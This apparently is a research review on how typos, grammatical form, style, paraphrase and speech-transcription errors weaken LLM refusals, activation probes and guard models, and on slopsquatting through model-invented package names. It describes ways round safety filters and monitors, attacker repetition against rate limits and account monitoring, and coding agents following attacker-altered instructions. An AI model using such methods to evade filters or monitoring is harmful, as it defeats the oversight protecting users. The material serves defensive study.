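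A request counted as successful if at least one of the ten responses was harmful. Compared with commands, the least safe form raised the success rate by between 15 points (Tulu 3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B). Counting any harmful response out of ten exaggerates what a user would see in a single attempt, and choosing the worst of seven forms after seeing the results inflates the gap a little, but chance can't plausibly explain most of the increase. Larger models were not reliably safer, since the larger version had the bigger gap in three of the eight model families.

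Using the models' internal activations, a simple classifier separated harmful from harmless requests about 70% of the time, whatever their grammatical form. Because the activations still carried information about harm, Klerings and colleagues looked for something else inside the models that affected refusal.

Researchers found an internal feature in Gemma 2 2B that was more active for commands. When they artificially strengthened it, the model refused every harmful non-command it had previously answered. Strengthening randomly chosen features had this effect 18% of the time. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse 49% to 66% of the harmless non-commands it had answered before. These harmless requests covered sensitive topics, and the researchers found no sign that the form of a command alone makes a model refuse everyday requests. Refusal seems to depend on harmful content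 and grammatical form together.

#### The role of training data

The likely source is the data that developers use to train models to follow instructions. Klerings and colleagues found that in such data for three model families, 59% to 87% of the prompts they classified ended in a command and the rest in a question. To test whether this imbalance matters, they trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B that differed only in their safety examples.

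When the safety examples were all written as commands, the model gave a harmful response to 85% of requests in the most vulnerable form. Using examples in mixed forms cut this to 8% and barely changed the model's general abilities, but harmful responses to plain commands rose from 0% to 23%. The paper describes this as reducing the worst case from 85% to 8%, although commands were now the worst case. The researchers suggest that the mixed set contained too few safety examples written as commands to outweigh the many ordinary commands in the rest of the data.

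The style of a request has a similar effect. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) studied phrases that specify the format of an answer, such as "create a list of". These phrases are common in harmless requests, but they also appear in the harmful requests of standard safety tests. The researchers compared how 36 models responded to 2,134 such harmful requests with and without these phrases. 32 of the models gave harmful answers more often when the phrases were included.

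This comparison has a weakness, because removing the phrase can leave only a topic, which may make it unclear what the user wants done with it. A training experiment by Xiao and colleagues gives firmer evidence. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless requests for lists or poems, the model became more likely to comply with harmful requests in the style it had been trained on. The effect grew with the share of training examples in that style, but the position of the phrase made little difference.

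The researchers' remedy, SafeStyle, adds a small number of refusals to the training data, written in the same styles as the rest of that data. They tested it on three models with six styles and compared it with five other defences. Only SafeStyle fully preserved the models' safety, and it did not make them worse at adopting the style.

In both studies, the effect of a request's form on refusals depended on which examples the model had seen in that form. Models refused most reliably when requests took the same form as their safety examples, and they complied more often when requests were in a style they had seen mainly in harmless requests.

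### How far this applies to typos

Typos could affect refusal through the same kind of association. If misspellings in a model's training data appear mostly in ordinary conversations and hardly ever in safety examples, the model might learn to treat them as a sign that a request is harmless. The opposite also seems possible, since errors in Arabic requests made both ALLaM and Llama refuse many more harmless ones.

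Unlike a change of grammar, such as turning a command into a question, a typo can also affect refusal by breaking up the word that makes a request harmful. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, argue that altered spellings can split such words into harmless-looking tokens while the model still interprets the request correctly. They used spellings designed to test a model's defences, so accidental typos may have this effect much less often.

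The sizes of these effects don't generalize from one study to another. The increases of 15 to 71 points with changes in grammar were measured for the most vulnerable form, with ten attempts per request. David and colleagues made one attempt per request and found a net change of 1 point, even though half of their mistyped requests had a typo in every second word. The drop in refusals on noisy Arabic lies between these results, but the language is different and the kind of noise is unknown.

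Researchers could test this explanation because the training data for Tulu 3 and OLMo is public. They could count the misspellings in the safety and ordinary examples, then train two copies of a model that differ only in whether some of the safety examples contain realistic typos. The experiment would also need mistyped harmless requests, since a model could otherwise learn to refuse anything with a typo. It should also include clean commands, because the mixed grammatical forms used by Klerings and colleagues made their model less safe on them.

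## Whether safety filters still catch misspelled and misheard requests

A safety filter interprets each request separately from the main model, so it can fail on a misspelling that the model understands. A list of banned words that includes "password" won't match "passwird". A guard model may also miss the misspelling, because it has its own tokeniser and training data and may be much smaller than the model it protects.

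Another option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes for each token. The main model usually understands typos, but a simple probe may still miss a misspelled request because it reads the activations at only one token, while the model can draw on those at every token when it replies.

### Missed messages at a fixed false-alarm rate

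David and colleagues tested a probe of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B in a paper for the ICML 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. They trained the probe on clean messages from 29 public datasets to distinguish malicious messages, such as scams and attempts to override a developer's instructions, from harmless ones. They then added up to five errors to each test message, mostly near the end: a mistyped letter in the last word, another in an earlier word, a stray capital, a full stop in place of a question mark, and a missing or extra full stop.

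With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless messages, the probe caught 97.4% of clean malicious messages but only 85.4% of mistyped ones. Out of 1,000 malicious messages, it would miss 26 if they were clean and 146 if they were mistyped.

The probe still ranked the messages almost as well as before. Its AUC, the probability that a random malicious message scores higher than a random harmless one, fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925. Detection can fall much further than AUC because it depends on whether a malicious message scores above the threshold. Suppose a malicious message outscores 99.5% of harmless messages, and a typo lowers its score until it outscores only 98.5%. If the threshold lies between those two scores, the probe no longer flags the message, though its rank has barely changed. If 12% of malicious messages dropped this much, AUC would fall by only about 0.001.

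Moving the threshold can't restore the lost detection without raising the false-alarm rate. The 85.4% figure already seems to reflect an adjusted threshold, since the paper's curves mark the point at which the probe flags 1% of harmless messages with the same slips. If a developer accepted a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe would miss only 33 of every 1,000 mistyped malicious messages, but it would flag 50 of every 1,000 harmless ones instead of 10.

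### A large change that fades quickly

To find out why the probe failed, David and colleagues compared the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B on 100 prompts with and without neighbouring-key typos. At the mistyped token, the activation vector turned by an average of 43° to 56°, depending on the model and layer, while its length stayed about the same. The change faded over the following tokens, and after about ten it was less than 15% of its initial size.

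At the end of a prompt, a typo ten tokens earlier turned the vector by only 4.7°, while the vectors for two unrelated prompts differed by 34.6° on average. Zenity Labs compares the 34.6° with larger angles measured at the mistyped token itself, which makes a typo seem to matter more than a complete change of subject. That comparison is misleading because the model was reading a different piece of text at that token.

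The slips did so much damage because they were close to the token the probe reads. When the researchers mistyped every second word, there were far more typos, but the probe lost only 6.9 percentage points of detection instead of 12.0. A few slips early in a long message should therefore cause fewer misses than the main result suggests. A more powerful classifier that read the same token lost 12.5 points, so the choice of token mattered more than the type of classifier.

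The best repair tested reads the model's activations at a later position. Software adds a fixed, correctly spelled passage of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and a probe trained for this position reads the activations at the end of the passage. The software then discards the passage, so it doesn't affect the model's answer. Another repair keeps the original position and adds similar errors to the training messages. The table shows how many of 1,000 malicious messages each probe would miss at a 1% false-alarm rate.

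| Probe | Missed when clean | Missed with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the last token | 26 | 146 |
| Reads the last token, trained with slips | 25 | 62 |
| Reads after the added passage | 7 | 14 |

The three probes that read every token lost at most 0.5 points when the errors were near the end. When every second word was mistyped, the probe that averaged all tokens equally lost 16.8 points, while the two that could favour the most informative tokens lost just under 4.

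All these rates come from test messages drawn from the same datasets as the training messages. When the researchers held out whole datasets, the original probe caught only 38.9% of malicious messages at a 1% false-alarm rate, even without typos. Reading the probe after the added passage raised this to 47.2%. Unfamiliar kinds of message therefore reduce this probe's detection rate much more than typos do.

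The researchers work for Zenity, a security vendor that uses probes like this one, so the company has a commercial interest in both the problem and the fix. Zenity has published the code, so others can check the results. The change in activations appeared in three models, but the detection rates all come from Llama 3.1 8B.

### Guard models and misspelt text

Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) directly tested guard models on typing errors in Polish in *PL-Guard*. They had models label 900 texts as safe or unsafe, then inserted between 1 and 20 errors into each text, including neighbouring-key typos, missing letters, lost accents and scanning errors. They call the altered texts adversarial, but a program placed the errors at random, so these are synthetic noise.

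The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the safe and unsafe labels. A perfect model would score 1, and one that labelled everything unsafe would score 0.44.

| Model | Clean text | Text with errors |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on similar Polish texts | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.826 | 0.792 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.840 | 0.753 |
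| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.812 | 0.559 |

HerBERT, a small Polish language model, had the smallest drop in score. Its training texts came from the same collection as the test texts, which gave it an advantage over models built for English, such as WildGuard. GPT-4.1's score fell far more than GPT-4o-mini's. It is unclear from the scores whether GPT-4.1 missed harmful texts or flagged harmless ones.

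Developers who compare safety filters only on clean text can end up choosing the less robust one. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained HerBERT on about 143,500 more clean examples, many of them machine-translated, its score on clean text rose from 0.927 to 0.935, but its score on text with errors fell from 0.913 to 0.879. The same data improved Llama Guard on both kinds of text.

These results are only a rough guide to what happens when users mistype requests. Most of the texts in the collection were answers written by language models, which rarely make typos. Some altered texts also had digits in the middle of words, and 20 errors in a short text is far more than people normally make.

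### Guard models and paraphrases

Paraphrasing a correctly spelled response can also change a guard model's verdict. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open guard models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on paraphrases of chatbot responses. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The two sentences don't mean quite the same thing, since only the second mentions anything unsafe.

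The researchers counted how often at least one paraphrase of a response changed a guard model's verdict. This happened less than 1% of the time when the model was confident that the original was safe, but 36% to 75% of the time, depending on the model, when it was confident that the original was unsafe. Changes from unsafe to safe are more dangerous because they could let harmful text through. The rates for unsafe responses may rest on very few responses, since two of them match 5 out of 14 and 17 out of 32. Counting any change among several paraphrases also gives a higher rate than testing a single paraphrase would.

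To reduce these changes, Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard model to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. Training towards the average score made the verdicts more consistent, partly by pushing scores towards "safe", but lowered accuracy on a separate safety benchmark. The researchers therefore used a lower target when a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest.

With this method, the average flip rate fell by between 45% and 81%. For Llama Guard 3 8B it fell from 44.5% to 24.7%. The average gives equal weight to responses the model had rated safe, unsafe and uncertain, however many there were of each, so it isn't necessarily the share of all responses whose verdict changed. Accuracy on the benchmark rose for five of the six models and hardly changed for the other.

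The training helped only partly with styles it had not included, such as legal language and pirate talk. Llama Guard 3 8B changed 37% of its confident "unsafe" verdicts, down from 58%, but 10% of its confident "safe" ones, up from 6%.

Training on paraphrases might do little to help with misspellings, which can break words into unfamiliar tokens. The study also changed only the chatbot's responses, not users' requests.

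### Confidence thresholds set on clean text

Safety filters often report a confidence score, and developers decide how high it must be before software acts without human review. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) tested whether such thresholds still work when requests contain typing errors. Two models, Jev and Laya, read requests to a voice assistant and chose which of five intents each one expressed. The test didn't involve safety, but a safety filter with a confidence threshold would face the same problem if errors affected its scores.

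Brom set thresholds on clean requests so that at least 95% of the decisions made without review should be correct, and repeated this with 1,000 different samples. The noisy requests had typos in 10% of words, swapped words, no capitals or punctuation, and missing accents. The last column of the table shows how often the thresholds gave less than 95% accuracy on these noisy requests.

| Model and language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Threshold failed on noisy text |
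|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 75% |
| Laya (fine-tuned), Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 100% |
| Laya (fine-tuned), English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 97% |

None of these thresholds failed on clean text. A threshold counted as failing if accuracy fell even slightly below 95%, so a failure rate of 100% overstates the damage. Still, noise more than doubled the fine-tuned Laya's errors, from 27 to 61 per 1,000 requests. A method with a formal statistical guarantee also failed, because the guarantee holds only if new requests resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

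High confidence also didn't mean that a decision was secure. When Brom searched for the most damaging single typo in each of 200 Portuguese requests, these typos changed 27.5% of the fine-tuned Laya's decisions. The median confidence in those decisions had been 0.9999 before the typos. Accidental typos would probably change far fewer decisions.

Adding noise to half of the training requests raised accuracy on noisy Portuguese from 93.0% to 94.6%, with no measurable loss on clean text. Brom also advises setting thresholds using requests that resemble real traffic, including its errors. Brom labels all the noise results exploratory, although the analysis was planned before the tests ran.

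### Safety judgements on speech

*LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) studied how transcription errors affect safety judgements, using spoken dialogues in synthetic voices. GPT-4o rewrote one turn of a harmless dialogue to make it unsafe, using eight categories of harm and five levels of severity. Models acting as judges then scored each dialogue's safety from 0 to 1. Sensitivity was the drop in average score between harmless and unsafe dialogues, at the severity level where this drop was smallest.

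Llama 3.1 8B, which judged text alone, had a sensitivity of 0.457 with correct transcripts. Its sensitivity fell to 0.282 with transcripts from a large version of the Whisper recogniser, although Whisper got only about 2% of the words in unsafe turns wrong. Sensitivity here is a difference between average scores, so it doesn't measure how many unsafe dialogues a filter would miss. The judge ranked severity levels almost as well with Whisper's transcripts, putting 92% of pairs in the right order instead of 94%.

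Ivry and Watanabe suggest that only a few words in a dialogue reveal the harm, so a small transcription error can remove the evidence. This can't easily explain the whole drop, because sensitivity was about the same (0.288) with transcripts from a smaller version of Whisper, which got 5.3% of words wrong. Both versions may have changed something else that affects the judge, such as how the text is divided into turns.

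Other judges reacted differently to the large Whisper's transcripts. The sensitivity of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.080 to 0.015 when it received only text, while that of Qwen2.5-Omni, which also received the audio, rose from 0.090 to 0.127. The recogniser's word error rate doesn't predict the effect, so a developer needs to test a filter with the recogniser that will supply its transcripts.

Recognition errors also varied by category of harm. The large Whisper got 2.8% of words wrong in turns about self-harm and 3.1% in a general category of concerning content, compared with 1.5% to 1.8% in the other six. The smaller version made more errors in every category but showed the same pattern.

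The researchers expect this pattern in real speech too, because the synthetic voice had almost no effect on recognition in harmless dialogues. They didn't check this for unsafe turns, where the voice may have produced distressed speech less clearly. A higher error rate also doesn't prove that filters miss more messages about self-harm. But a person in distress may pause for a long time, which makes Whisper more likely to invent text, and a filter could then flag words nobody said.

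## What an attacker can gain from ordinary errors

Errors can make a model less accurate without giving an attacker anything to exploit. If a typo leads to a wrong answer in arithmetic, the user loses and nobody gains. A weakness caused by ordinary errors is exploitable only if it meets four conditions:

1. The attacker can cause the error, or can predict errors that other people will make.
2. The effect serves the attacker, for example by getting malicious software onto someone's computer.
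3. The error works better for the attacker than the same request without it.
4. The effect survives the other safeguards, such as filters, account monitoring and human checks.

An attacker may be a user who misspells a request in the hope that the model will stop refusing it. An attacker may also profit at a user's expense when the user's honest mistake leads the model to give advice that benefits the attacker.

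### When the user is the attacker

Anyone can add typos to a request, so the first condition holds. The model receives the same text whether the typos are deliberate or accidental. The second condition holds only if the model still understands the request well enough to give a usable answer, which heavy misspelling makes less likely.

Evidence for the third condition is weak. Zenity Labs reports that random variation in requests can weaken safety training, but it tested only small open models, the oldest from 2024. Almost as many requests moved towards refusal as away from it.

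Even a tiny effect could matter to an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, if *p* is 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 39%.

An attacker can also repeat a request that has no errors and may get a different response, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The table compares this with adding errors, using success rates invented for illustration.

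| Attempts | With errors (0.5% each) | Without errors (0.4% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 39% | 33% |
| 500 | 92% | 87% |

In this example, most of the gain over 100 attempts comes from repetition, and the typos add only six percentage points. A study that reports success after many mistyped attempts therefore needs to try the clean request the same number of times.

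The attempts are unlikely to be independent, because each one puts the same question to the same model. If the model refuses one misspelt version, it will probably refuse the next. An average success rate of 0.5% could mean that one request in 100 succeeds half the time and the other 99 never do. Someone with a particular request would then have about a 1% chance of success after 100 attempts, rather than the 39% expected if the attempts were independent. *The Instability of Safety* offers some support for this pattern, since 68% of its harmful requests received the same verdict in all 20 runs.

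An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts. But changes chosen that way are adversarial perturbations, so their success wouldn't show that ordinary errors are dangerous.

A rate limit of ten attempts in total would lower the 39% to about 5%, but a limit of ten per day would only spread the 100 attempts over ten days. Account monitoring can help more. If a provider notices one failed attempt in ten and closes the account the first time it does, an attacker with unlimited attempts would succeed before losing the account only about 5% of the time.

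Monitoring can also work without interpreting the misspelt words correctly, because a long run of similar refused requests is suspicious in itself. An attacker can weaken both safeguards by opening new accounts, and neither applies to an open model running on the attacker's own computer. However, someone who controls the model has more direct ways to change its behaviour than making typos.

### When the user mistypes a library name

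Programmers build software from packages, which they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An install command fetches the package whose name exactly matches the one in the command, and it can run that package's code immediately. Attackers exploited typos in these names long before language models wrote code. *SpellBound* (2020) describes typosquatting, in which someone uploads a package under a name that people might confuse with a real one, such as "loadsh" for "lodash". A developer can become a victim without making a typo, because installing a package also installs the packages it depends on.

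A coding assistant may correct a misspelt package name in a request, or it may accept the name and write an install command for it. The command fails if no package has that name, but if an attacker has registered it, the user installs the attacker's code.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, measured how often this first step goes wrong. They tested 17 open models, with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, on 270 requests, most of them impossible to fulfil as written, and 91 similar requests that were possible. Some named packages that don't exist, and others contained misspelt names of real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses and counted a corrected name as a success. Its judgements matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

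| Request | Responses that invented something |
|---|---|
| Misspelt name of a real package | 14% |
| Nonexistent Python package | 63% |
| Nonexistent Rust package | 87% |
| Nonexistent npm package | 94% |
| Possible request, for comparison | 5% |

Models were far better at catching a typo than at noticing that a plausible, correctly spelled name didn't exist. A misspelling usually resembles a well-known name that the model can correct it to, whereas an entirely fictional package doesn't. When models made things up in response to impossible requests, they gave no warning two thirds of the time. One model attributed a nonexistent package to Microsoft.

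The 14% is a rough figure because each category had only 6 to 20 requests and each model answered each request once. The typo may not explain all of it, since models also invented something in 5% of the possible requests, although those covered many other tasks. Small models probably account for much of the problem. In the wider group of requests that includes misspelt names, models with up to 7 billion parameters invented something 34% of the time, compared with 13% for those with at least 80 billion. Dasu and colleagues also cite Twist and colleagues (2025), who found that misspellings can lead models to import libraries that don't exist.

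These results suggest that a typo makes a request to a model somewhat riskier. But a developer who mistypes a name in an install command requests the wrong package every time, while the models caught about six in seven misspellings. Using a model could therefore reduce the risk of typosquatting, though nobody appears to have directly compared it with typing the command by hand.

### Invented packages without a typo

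Attackers have less need for typos because models also invent package names in response to ordinary questions. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on programming questions from Stack Overflow and on tasks that a language model wrote from package descriptions. The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code.

The researchers collected package names from install commands and also asked each model which packages its code or the original task required. They checked the names against lists from the two registries. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% referred to packages that didn't exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for open ones.

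Many of the invented package names were predictable. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated 500 requests that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names appeared in all ten repetitions and 39% did not appear again. An attacker could find the recurring names by prompting the same model, then register them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Hallucinations Create "Slopsquatting" Supply Chain Threat* credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with the term for this attack, slopsquatting.

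Most invented package names didn't look like typos. Only 13.4% of the Python names were within two characters of a real package name, while almost half differed by at least six characters. The Czech Root.cz article *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* reports that 38% came from merging two real names. The study found only that 38% differed from a real name by three to five characters, which doesn't show how the model produced them.

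The overall rates may be somewhat too high. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, point out that earlier counts treated modules supplied with a programming language, such as Python's "math", as inventions because they don't appear in a registry. They estimate that this error raises the Python rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. The counts could also miss some inventions, because a name that an attacker had already registered would count as real.

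#### Results from newer models

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models on the same prompts: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned didn't exist at the time. This is close to the rate for commercial models in 2024. Open models did much worse than commercial ones that year, but DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, did not. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which could make the rates too low.

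All five models invented the same 104 package names. Of these, 54 are one edit away from a registered name, so close matches may be more common among names that many models invent. However, the two registries contain about five million names, so some close matches will be coincidences.

Churilov also found that 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) had been registered within about six months, and that at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect the code of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers protecting the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

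The list of 104 shared names was accidentally public during those months, but people registered those names no more often than comparable unpublished ones. The comparison was too small to rule out a modest effect, since it could reliably have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or larger.

#### Evidence that people install them

Harmless tests show that package names that models invent can reach real projects. Root.cz describes an empty package that the security researcher Bar Lanyado published as "huggingface-cli", a name that models often gave in place of "huggingface_hub". It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. In another case, references to the invented package "react-codeshift" spread to 237 code repositories on GitHub. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News reported in *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) that a researcher registered the name to protect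 it, and that downloads followed.

Criminals seem to have adopted the method too. According to Root.cz, in October 2025 Koi Security linked package names in a campaign called PhantomRaven to slopsquatting. Attackers also register web addresses that models invent. Kumari's *What is AI squatting?* describes a nonexistent marketplace address that several models gave for a national postal operator. Attackers registered it 23 days after researchers noticed it and used it to collect payment card details.

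None of these accounts mentions a user's typo. They show that the second condition can hold for invented names, but not that ordinary errors help the attacker.

### Defences against invented packages

Checking whether a package exists doesn't stop an attacker who has registered the name, and if nobody has registered it, installation would fail anyway. Any defence that treats every registered name as safe has this weakness, including a filter that acts while the model writes. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring at that stage, so its protection would depend on which names it trusted.

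Spracklen and colleagues tried three ways to make models invent fewer package names. They added relevant real packages to the prompt, asked the model to check its own suggestions, or trained it further on answers that contained only existing packages. The table shows the share of package names that didn't exist.

| Defence | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
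| Real packages in the prompt | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Model checks its own names | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Further training | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Further training worked best but made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek Coder's score on the HumanEval programming test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama, which tended to classify almost any package as valid.

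The best defence also depends on the request. Djire and colleagues tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that naming a made-up package in the prompt raised the rate of invented names by up to 45 percentage points. For such prompts, supplying real package information and having the model check its own output worked better than changing how it chose its tokens. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), by contrast, a coding model installed only one of ten made-up packages under the name requested. It replaced six of the others with real packages and at least two with other invented names.

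Coding agents need stronger checks because they can install packages without a person reading the names. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested agents with project instructions that an attacker had altered. The agents followed the instructions, although the same models recognised the attacks when asked. Adding a security instruction and an automatic check of each package's name, source and version before installation closed most of this gap. Such a check could also catch a user's typo.

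Root.cz reports that the npm registry rejects names too close to those of existing projects, which should make slight misspellings harder to exploit than wholly invented names. But Churilov's shared list includes five npm names that are one edit away from a registered package, and the security company Socket judged that an outsider could register them.

### An attack surface or a reliability fault

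Zenity Labs calls ordinary noise a "low-end attack surface" because typos require no money, technical skill or access to the model's internals. It also argues that robustness to typos and robustness to attacks are not separate problems for tools that monitor a model's activations. Its best evidence is a probe that missed more than five times as many malicious messages when they contained ordinary errors.

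For that probe, errors clearly meet the third condition. It is less certain that they meet the fourth, because a message that gets past the probe must still get the main model to comply, and typos didn't clearly make the models more likely to do so. A developer who relies on the probe alone has more reason to worry than one who also uses other safeguards.

Hu and colleagues treat input errors as a reliability problem and call them benign. The argument for this view is that attackers already have better options. They can repeat an error-free request or search for changes to it that work. To spread malicious packages, they can use package names that models invent even when the prompt has no typos. Current evidence doesn't show that ordinary errors offer a clear advantage over any of these methods.

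The two views differ partly because Zenity Labs looks at how much protection a defender loses when messages contain errors, while the reliability view depends on how much more an attacker gains from errors than from other methods. The evidence on refusals and package names favours the reliability view, but attackers can still exploit a filter that works only on tidy text.

A direct test would compare clean requests, requests with accidental errors, and requests with deliberately chosen changes, with the same number of attempts for each. Researchers would run it against a complete system, including its filters and account monitoring, and count usable harmful answers rather than all responses that aren't refusals. No one appears to have published such a test.

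### Why blocking misspelt text would punish honest users

Rejecting every misspelt message would stop some attacks, but nearly all the messages it blocked would be honest. Suppose that 9% of honest messages contain a spelling error, as in the WaLLM study, that one message in 10,000 is malicious, and that every malicious message contains one. Out of a million messages, the rule would block all 100 malicious ones and about 90,000 honest ones.

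Attackers could get around a rule against misspelled prompts by using a spell checker. People writing in a second language, or in a dialect or spelling system the checker doesn't recognise, would find it harder to comply. Programmers would have trouble too, because many genuine package names, such as "lodash", aren't dictionary words.

Developers can reduce the risk without rejecting these messages. For example, they can make the filter more robust, as Zenity Labs did with its probe. For package names, an assistant could ask "Did you mean lodash?" before it installs anything.
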